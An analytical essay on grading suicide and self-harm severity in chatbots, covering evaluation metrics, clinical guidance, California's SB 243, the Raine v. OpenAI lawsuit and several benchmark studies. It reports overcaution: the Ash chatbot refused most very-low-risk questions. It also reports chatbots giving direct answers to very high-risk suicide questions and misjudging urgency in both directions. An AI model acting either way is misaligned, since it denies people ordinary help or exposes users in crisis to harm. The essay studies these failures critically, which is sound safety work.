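There might not be enough reviewers anyway. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users a week implies about 800 million users in total, and this classifier would flag about nine million of them. Spending five minutes on each flagged user would take roughly 19,000 reviewers working full time.

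A second check on the flagged conversations would reduce the number of flags. If it had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would pass on 1,215 real cases and about 1,000 false ones per million users. About 55% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of real cases. Two language models reading the same text will probably share many errors, so the actual gain would be smaller.

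### The clinical warning against risk bands

For decades, clinicians have used scores to decide who gets help, and some of their guidelines now tell them to stop. *Self-harm* (NG225, 2022), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells staff not to use risk scales, or bands of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm. Nor should staff use them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. The guideline tells staff to ask instead what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

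Little evidence supports this advice, despite its firm wording. According to NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), the committee found no study that compared patients who had a risk assessment with patients who hadn't. It relied on two British studies that compared assessments by different professionals, although neither met the review's criteria. The committee based most of the recommendations on its members' experience. They had seen services refuse some treatments to anyone below "high" risk, and they worried that assigning patients to a risk band makes their risk look fixed when it can change.

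Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that the evidence is too thin to support such definite advice from NICE. They accept that denial of care is a real danger but point out that nobody has tested whether it happens more often with risk tools than with clinicians' unaided judgement. Fazel helped develop some of these tools. The paper contrasts NICE's position with a 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which treats screening with validated tools as part of routine care and calls for more research on prediction models.

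*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies and provides stronger evidence against relying on predictions. In the studies that followed people over time, the algorithms flagged only 45% of the people who died by suicide and 46% of those who went to hospital after self-harm. Of the people flagged for suicide, 6% died by suicide, and 17% of those flagged for self-harm went on to self-harm. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

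Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful, identifying five models that did well on new patients. In the typical test on new data, a person who later harmed themselves scored higher than one who didn't about 81% of the time. The two reviews are compatible because, when the outcome is rare, a model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

Under the cost formula, an inexpensive response may be justified even when the hit rate is low. Spittal's team cites a simulation in which follow-up contact after a prediction could be cost-effective even if the test caught only 17% of cases, provided its specificity was 95%. They object that people below the threshold, who include most of those who later die, may get no help. This is a good reason for a chatbot to offer more help when a score is high, but never to withhold help because a score is low. A user who asks for a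 helpline number should get one whatever the classifier's score.

Asking people to rate their own risk may also work about as well as scoring them on a scale. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises a study in which most scales predicted further self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

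### Responding to what someone has said

Most of this evidence concerns predictions, but a harm classifier doesn't have to predict anything. If a user writes that they have chosen a date for a suicide attempt, a reader can immediately confirm that the message says this. A prediction that the user will attempt suicide takes months to check and will usually be wrong.

Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A user with a suicide plan still needs urgent help, even though most such users will survive. Krishnan and colleagues similarly describe their four levels as a stand-in for how intense a response the text warrants.

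NICE's guideline also uses degrees in this way. It tells general practice staff to prioritise referral when someone's distress is "rising, high or sustained", their suicidal intent is increasing, or they ask for more support. A chatbot's position is closer to a teacher's than to a psychiatrist's, and the guideline tells teachers and other people outside healthcare to find out whether there is an immediate safety concern and make sure the person knows about helplines.

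If a dashboard calls level 1 "low risk", staff will read it as a forecast. A better name describes what the user said, such as "expressed a wish to be dead". Saltz and Leibowicz also note that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, so a system should update the level as the user writes, and an old level shouldn't make a new warning seem less serious.

NICE's objection still partly applies, because using levels to decide who gets human review rations help, and a user who hides a plan will get less of it. Keeping crisis resources easy for everyone to find would reduce the harm.

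### What California's law asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation. As enacted, it allows a companion chatbot to engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

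A binary flag could satisfy the referral duty, because the law describes one trigger and one response. The flag would have to cover everything that counts as suicidal ideation, a term the law doesn't define. OpenAI's moderation categories don't describe passive ideation, so an operator who relied on them might miss users the law covers.

The law states the measurement duty in a single sentence and doesn't define "evidence-based" or "measuring". Krishnan and colleagues argue that laws like this one are making it a compliance requirement to distinguish passive distress from active planning. Their claim goes further than the law's text, which mentions no levels of severity and doesn't require different responses to different users.

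The sentence also appears in the section on annual reports, which begin in July 2027. The only number operators must report is how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A court could reasonably decide that a well-tested yes-or-no detector "measures" ideation by counting cases, or that measuring something means finding out how much of it there is. Graded levels tested against clinicians' ratings would be safer under either reading. An untested confidence score would be hard to defend under both, especially since moderation tools tend to over-predict the most severe level.

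Readers will learn little about users from the reported number of referrals. In the million-user example, an operator that sent one notification to each flagged user would report 11,335 referrals, although only 1,500 users had shown the signs. If the operator lowered its threshold the next year, the number would rise even if its users had not changed.

The law also gives operators a reason to set low thresholds for referrals. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Failing to refer a suicidal user could be a violation, but showing a referral banner to a user who doesn't need it isn't.

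Detection also reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may need to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. Weekly severity scores for someone's suicidal thoughts would reveal more than a count of banners. The law keeps personal information out of the annual reports but doesn't limit how long operators can store these scores.

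### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

In the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, redirected Adam to safety resources or flagged messages for human review. They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

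OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It stated in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). His family alleges that ChatGPT offered crisis resources only some of the time (Fortune, 2025).

The case seems unresolved, with no verdict or settlement reported by early December 2026. OpenAI also faces a growing number of other suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October.

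If the family's numbers are right, sending every message that scored above 90% to human review would have given reviewers 23 messages, and a 50% threshold would have given them 181. Either rule would have put the conversations in front of a person. A rule that counted flags over time could have done so too, even if no single message had scored above 50%. A more precise severity scale would have made no difference unless OpenAI had also decided what to do at each level.

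## Testing whether a classifier measures severity

A response plan with several thresholds works only if the classifier assigns messages the right severity levels. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this because it weights every mistake equally. A classifier could be right about 90% of messages and still rate every emergency too low.

### Five measures and what they hide

Suppose a test set has 100 messages: 40 at level 1, 30 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, the level for emergencies. Three invented classifiers each get 90 messages right and 10 wrong:

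- X puts all ten emergencies at level 3
- Y puts ten level 1 messages at level 2
- Z puts ten level 1 messages at level 4

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Adjacent accuracy | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Miss rate at level 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

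Macro F1 gives every level equal weight, so X's score drops sharply because it never gets an emergency right. But macro F1 doesn't measure the size of an error. Z scores a little lower than Y only because level 4 has fewer messages than level 2, so ten false alarms lower the F1 for level 4 more than they would for level 2.

Quadratic weighted kappa does count the size of errors. Like ordinary kappa, it corrects for luck, but it weights each error by the square of its distance:

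κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of messages at true level i that the classifier put at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number that would land there by chance if the classifier handed out the same labels at random. X's ten errors are each one level off, so the top sum is 10. X handed out 40 labels of level 1, 30 of level 2, 30 of level 3 and none of level 4, which gives these chance numbers, already multiplied by the squared distance:

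| True level | Put at level 1 | Put at level 2 | Put at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 messages) | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 (30 messages) | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 (20 messages) | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 (10 messages) | 36 | 12 | 3 |

For example, 40% of the ten emergencies would land at level 1 by chance. Those four messages have a weight of 3² each, so they contribute 36 to the table's total of 170. Kappa is therefore 1 − 10/170, or 0.94.

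Kappa doesn't show where the errors fall. X and Y have nearly the same kappa, and Z's is far lower, although Z catches every emergency and X catches none. Kappa also depends on the test set. A set with many messages at both ends of the scale has more disagreement expected by chance, which usually raises kappa even if the classifier is no better.

Mean absolute error is the average number of levels by which the classifier is off. It doesn't distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low, so X and Y get the same score. Adjacent accuracy is the share of messages that the classifier puts at the right level or one next to it. This is very lenient on a short scale, where the right level and its neighbors make up most of the scale.

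The miss rate at the top level is the share of emergencies that the classifier rates at a lower level. It is the only measure here that isolates X's failure, but a classifier that called everything an emergency would get a perfect 0%, so a builder needs to report the number of false alarms as well.

### OpenAI's moderation scores against prompted models

Krishnan and colleagues directly tested whether deployed moderation tools measure severity. Over one week in May 2026, they copied 516 posts by hand from a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, put 127 posts at the lowest level (Indicator), 54 at Ideation, 123 at Behavior and 212 at Attempt, which also covers immediate danger.

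Kim then relabelled 20 of the posts, and two psychiatrists from Kim's department independently labelled the same 20. No two labels for a post differed by more than one level, and the weighted kappas were between 0.94 and 0.96. But a random sample of 20 posts would include only about two at the Ideation level, so this check provides little evidence about the level on which every automated method performed worst.

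The team combined the OpenAI moderation endpoint's three self-harm scores into a weighted sum and divided it into four levels. They gave the language models a prompt that defined each level and asked for a single-letter reply.

| Method | F1 for high against low severity | Macro F1, four levels | Weighted kappa | Mean error, in levels | Adjacent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation scores | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.68 | 86% |
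| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.54 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.855 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.59 | 93% |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.858 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Random guessing | 0.565 | 0.238 | 0.000 | 1.33 | 59% |

The moderation scores were best at separating the two higher severity levels from the two lower ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at telling all four apart. Haiku's lead in macro F1 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.52 to 0.60 for Haiku, 0.35 to 0.44 for the moderation scores). Its lead in kappa is less certain because those intervals do overlap.

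The moderation scores failed mostly by rating posts too high. They put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at Attempt. If Attempt triggered an emergency response, a service would treat most people who were considering a method as if they were in immediate danger.

The high-low figures overstate performance because 335 of the 516 posts were at the two higher levels. A program that always answered "high" would have an F1 of 0.787. GPT-4o with the clinical prompt scored only 0.724, although it beat the moderation scores on the four levels. Several prompted models seem to have rated severe posts too low, the opposite fault to that of the moderation scores.

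This matters most at the top level, where Krishnan and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the miss rate. They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash put only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts at that level, missing 56%, even though it was instructed to choose the higher level when unsure. Its adjacent accuracy was still 91%. The moderation scores must have caught at least 167 of the 212, because their F1 for Attempt was at least 0.712 despite at least 90 false positives. For a service with one urgent response and plenty of reviewers, the moderation scores might be the safer choice even though they are the worse severity scale.

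#### A second set of short statements

The team also tested 405 single sentences that a clinician had written for a finer set of categories, which the team matched to the four levels. The 180 sentences at the lowest level did not refer to suicide. The prompted models reached kappas of 0.80 to 0.90, while kappas for the moderation scores stayed near 0.40.

On these sentences, the moderation scores' F1 for high against low severity fell from 0.86 to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 that always answering "high" would have scored. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to overrating the milder statements, but overrating alone can't explain it. Even if the tool had rated every mild statement as severe, it would also have had to miss at least 24 of the 135 severe ones to score as low as 0.43. Short, calm sentences about a plan may contain too little of the language that a moderation model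 associates with self-harm.

#### Examples and reasoning

Adding labelled examples to Claude Haiku's prompt improved how well it ordered posts by severity. The team set aside 64 posts as examples and tested the model on the other 452. Kappa rose from 0.698 to a peak of 0.769, and the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.44 levels. Macro F1 barely changed, from 0.555 with no examples to 0.567 with all 64, so anyone tracking only that metric would have missed the improvement.

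Asking Haiku to reason step by step before answering made it much worse on the Reddit posts, where kappa fell from 0.696 to 0.468. Krishnan and colleagues report that reasoning helped on the clinician's sentences, where accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. But kappa on those sentences fell from 0.88 to 0.83, so the model made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were larger.

Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning may help with short, clear texts but cause errors on long, messy ones. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* reports a result that doesn't fit that pattern well: reasoning prompts did slightly better than plain ones on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline. More worryingly, models caught only 38% to 44% of high-risk cases, whichever prompt was used.

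### What the comparison can't separate

The results fit the conclusion that a classifier built to grade severity beats one built to flag content, but several other differences could explain part of the gap.

Kim wrote the definitions of the levels, labelled every post and wrote the prompt for the language models. The models received the definitions Kim used to label the posts, while the moderation endpoint received only the posts. Kim finished the definitions and the prompt before labelling anything, so the labels can't have shaped the prompt. But a high score still partly measures how closely a model follows one psychiatrist's way of separating the levels. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a method that agrees more closely with that psychiatrist isn't necessarily more correct.

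This may also be why greater general ability didn't help. Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, had a macro F1 of 0.520 against Haiku's 0.562. The stronger model should have scored higher if the task were mainly to understand the posts, but extra ability might not help much in guessing where one psychiatrist would put a borderline post.

Another problem is that the team chose the cut points for the moderation scores by eye from a plot. In the simpler version of the method, which used only the higher of two self-harm scores, a post counted as Indicator if it scored below 0.10. But about three-quarters of the Indicator posts in the plot scored above 0.10, so that rule was bound to rate most of them too high. Better cut points would have helped at the lowest level, but they might not have helped at the next one, because the scores for neighbouring levels overlap heavily. A fair test would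 fit the cut points on some of the posts and measure performance on the rest, as the team did for its trained models.

Another limitation is that every post came from a crisis forum, so the 0.860 doesn't measure how well the moderation scores would find a suicidal user among people making everyday requests. The team also collected extra posts from the less common levels, mostly at the ends of the scale, which probably raised the kappas. They warn against using their data to estimate how many alerts a real service would produce.

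The labels record how a psychiatrist judged one piece of writing, without an interview or a medical history. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so this test can't show whether the moderation scores predict later suicide attempts better than Kim's levels do.

One result suggests that finer measurement does not always help. Krishnan and colleagues had a model score each post from 0 to 3 on eight features, including hopelessness, how specific a plan was and how soon it might happen. They then combined these scores with the moderation scores using fixed rules. The macro F1 was 0.393, about the same as for the moderation scores alone. Asking the model directly for a severity level worked better than this handmade formula, though the feature scores might still help a human reviewer.

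### An experiment that would isolate grading

Krishnan and colleagues propose two further tests. In the first, the same models would receive a prompt that names the clinical instrument but gives no definitions, to measure how much the definitions contribute. In the second, a separate clinical team would write its own definitions and label the posts. Both tests are worth doing, but neither would isolate the effect of grading, because every prompt would still use four levels.

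To isolate it, researchers would have to keep everything else fixed and change only the form of the output, much as the study of parents' ratings did for childhood depression. One model would read the same messages with the same written definitions, and return one of these:

- a single yes or no, for whether the message needs attention
- three separate yes-or-no answers, for whether it is above levels 1, 2 and 3
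- one of the four levels
- a severity score from 0 to 100

A separate team of clinicians would label the messages, which would include plenty of ordinary conversation. The researchers would set any thresholds on half of the data and test them on the other half. They would then convert every output into the same few responses, such as crisis resources and human review, and compare the total severity of the mistakes.

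If the three yes-or-no answers did as well as the four levels, the benefit would come from using several thresholds, not from putting them on one scale. If the 0 to 100 score did no better than the four levels, the extra precision would not help. If a single yes-or-no answer did almost as well as the other formats, the service would not need grades. A similar experiment could train one model on the full labels and an identical model on the same labels merged into two groups.

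The test would need many emergencies. If a classifier misses none of n emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 emergencies without a miss, and Krishnan's data has 212 posts at the top level.

Even this experiment would measure only agreement with clinicians. To learn whether graded responses help people, a company would have to randomly assign users to a graded or a yes-or-no system and later check whether they got help.

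### Right order, wrong level

A classifier can rank messages in nearly the right order and still assign them the wrong severity levels. Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) report the dangerous form of this failure in *MHDash*. They used GPT-4o to turn 1,000 labelled posts into ten-round conversations between a user and a supporter. They then tested two models they had trained on 700 of the conversations and six general models given only five examples.

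To measure order, they used Kendall's tau, which compares messages in pairs. In its simplest form:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. One of the trained models, RoBERTa-HA, had the highest tau of the eight, 0.656. It also caught 91% of the moderate cases and assigned the correct risk level in 68% of conversations, compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini. But both trained models missed every severe case, while GPT-4o mini caught them all.

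RoBERTa-HA probably behaved like classifier X and rated severe cases as moderate. Those cases would still rank above the milder ones, so its overall ranking would stay good. Severe cases were only 4.5% of the data, so the model had about 30 to learn from. If its internal probabilities still rank severe cases above moderate ones, lowering the threshold for the top level could identify some of the missed severe cases without retraining.

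The reported percentages imply that the test set had only eight severe cases, so a model that caught all eight could still miss more than a third of such cases in general. The conversations are also artificial, and their labels seem to come from the original posts, so a conversation might not express the danger its label indicates. Two of the six risk labels, "unsure" and "not related", have no obvious place in a ranking, which makes tau hard to interpret. The study is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

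#### Chatbots that rate too high

The opposite error appears in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 112 psychiatric cases with a language model's help, at four levels of urgency: routine care, or assessment within a week, within one or two days, or immediately. Each of the 15 chatbots read a message with all the relevant facts and chose a level.

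| True level | Share the chatbots got right |
|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% |
| Within a week | 19.6% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% |
| Emergency | 94.4% |

The chatbots did worse on cases that could wait up to a week than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. Four of them got none of those cases right. In 763 of the 786 total errors, the chatbot rated the case as more urgent than it was. The chatbots ranked the cases in mostly the same order but used different cutoffs between urgency levels.

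The team tested this explanation by working out a relabelling rule for each chatbot that converted its answers into better-placed levels. They then applied the rules to reworded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught no fewer emergencies. Because the cases were the same, this doesn't prove that the rules would work on new patients, but it suggests that recalibration alone could fix part of the problem.

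The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify errors, because it was high in almost 96% of answers, including all 23 that underrated an emergency. In many of those 23, the chatbot's answer noted that the person was deteriorating badly but gave a less urgent level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A classifier that scored only suicidal thoughts would also underrate such emergencies.

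Some of the errors at the middle levels may be due to wrong labels. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, pairs of clinicians agreed 63% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. The clinicians disagreed more about the two middle levels than about the lowest and highest. When the team counted only cases on which at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed, chatbots still did worst at the "within a week" level, but only six of those cases were at that level. A classifier can't be much more accurate than its labels, so a builder should report how often the raters agreed at each level alongside the classifier's results.

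### A monitor without levels

The Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application (ASTRA) avoids these problems by giving each whole conversation eight yes-or-no labels instead of grades. Four concern the user: thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and misuse of the tool. The other four concern the AI therapist: a poor response to self-harm, a poor response to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and rude or inappropriate remarks.

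*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) reports a test on 100 conversations invented by three clinicians. Two raters labelled each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5 labelled 50 of the conversations using the system's original prompt and the other 50 using a slightly revised one. In both rounds, accuracy was at least 0.90 for every category, but sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00.

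ASTRA's sensitivity was lowest for rude remarks in the second round. Eleven of the 50 conversations contained them, and ASTRA missed five. It raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 0.90 (45 of 50). A program that never flagged rudeness would have had an accuracy of 0.78.

The same pattern affects a more serious category than rude remarks. Over both rounds, ASTRA missed 6 of the 23 conversations in which the AI responded badly to a user's thoughts of self-harm, yet its accuracy for that category was 0.94. ASTRA found all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm, although roughly half of the risk behaviours in the conversations were subtle. With only 21 cases, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 84%.

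Errors also add up across categories, so a reviewer who reads all eight labels would see mistakes more often than they would expect from the accuracy figures. ASTRA made at least one mistake in 22 of the 100 conversations, or in 9 if only the four categories about self-harm and harm to others count.

ASTRA's much higher accuracy isn't comparable with Claude Haiku's 59% on the four levels in Krishnan's test. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and conversations that clinicians wrote to illustrate a category are probably clearer than forum posts. ASTRA would also give the same "yes" to a user who finds life pointless and one who has a specific plan. It could be a good detector for a service that shows everyone the same crisis resources, but Szoke's results don't show whether it could help decide whom to contact first.

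### The middle of the scale

Chatbots' responses can also show whether a system distinguishes levels of severity. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes an influential study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, though most of the study's results are now out of date. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide on a five-level scale, by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The scale therefore grades content rather than the danger to the user. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times.

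At the extremes, the chatbots mostly matched the clinicians. None gave a direct answer to a very high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones directly, though Gemini did so only 25% of the time. Between the extremes, the chatbots varied widely. ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions, Claude to 69% and Gemini to 20%. HealthDay (2025) reports that direct answers were not significantly less likely for low, medium or high-risk questions than for very low-risk ones.

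The models, which dated from late 2024, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies. The review also describes a study of cases involving veterans in which GPT-4o recommended hospital in every case, regardless of how acute the risk was.

Newer models have given mixed results on the same 30 questions. In *Beyond Simulations*, GPT-5 answered less often as risk rose, as a graded system should. It always answered very low-risk questions, and it answered about 90% of the time at low risk, 62% at medium, 34% at high and never at very high. Its successor, GPT-5.1, answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones (79% against 69%). It also gave direct answers to very high-risk questions 14% of the time, almost all of them to a single question. GPT-5.2 answered almost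 no very high-risk questions and answered high-risk ones 56% of the time. A model that passes a severity test may therefore fail it in its next version.

Most of that study's researchers work for the company that makes Ash, the mental health chatbot they compared with the GPT models. Ash never answered the high-risk questions, but it also answered very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, only 5% of the time. Ash was therefore more cautious than the GPT models, but not better at distinguishing between risk levels.

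An average response rate can also make a consistent chatbot look inconsistent. Ash answered medium-risk questions 18% of the time. It never answered eight of the ten, so it must have answered the other two more than 90% of the time. Ash was fairly consistent about which questions it answered, though it divided them differently from the clinicians. A builder should check the results for each question before deciding that a chatbot is inconsistent.

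McBain's group repeated its study in February and March 2026 with five models and 30,000 responses, this time sending every question through both the public app and the interface that developers use. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* that 4.6% of the apps' responses to very high-risk questions were direct, compared with 25% of responses through the developer interface. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48% and 80%.

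Cases in the middle of the severity range are still difficult. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide.

The difference between apps and developer interfaces affects the other tests too. Weilnhammer's team reached its 15 chatbots through a developer interface, so its results describe the underlying models, not the products people use. A company that builds its own chatbot on one of these models can't assume it will be as safe as the public app, so the company has to run the severity test on its own finished system.
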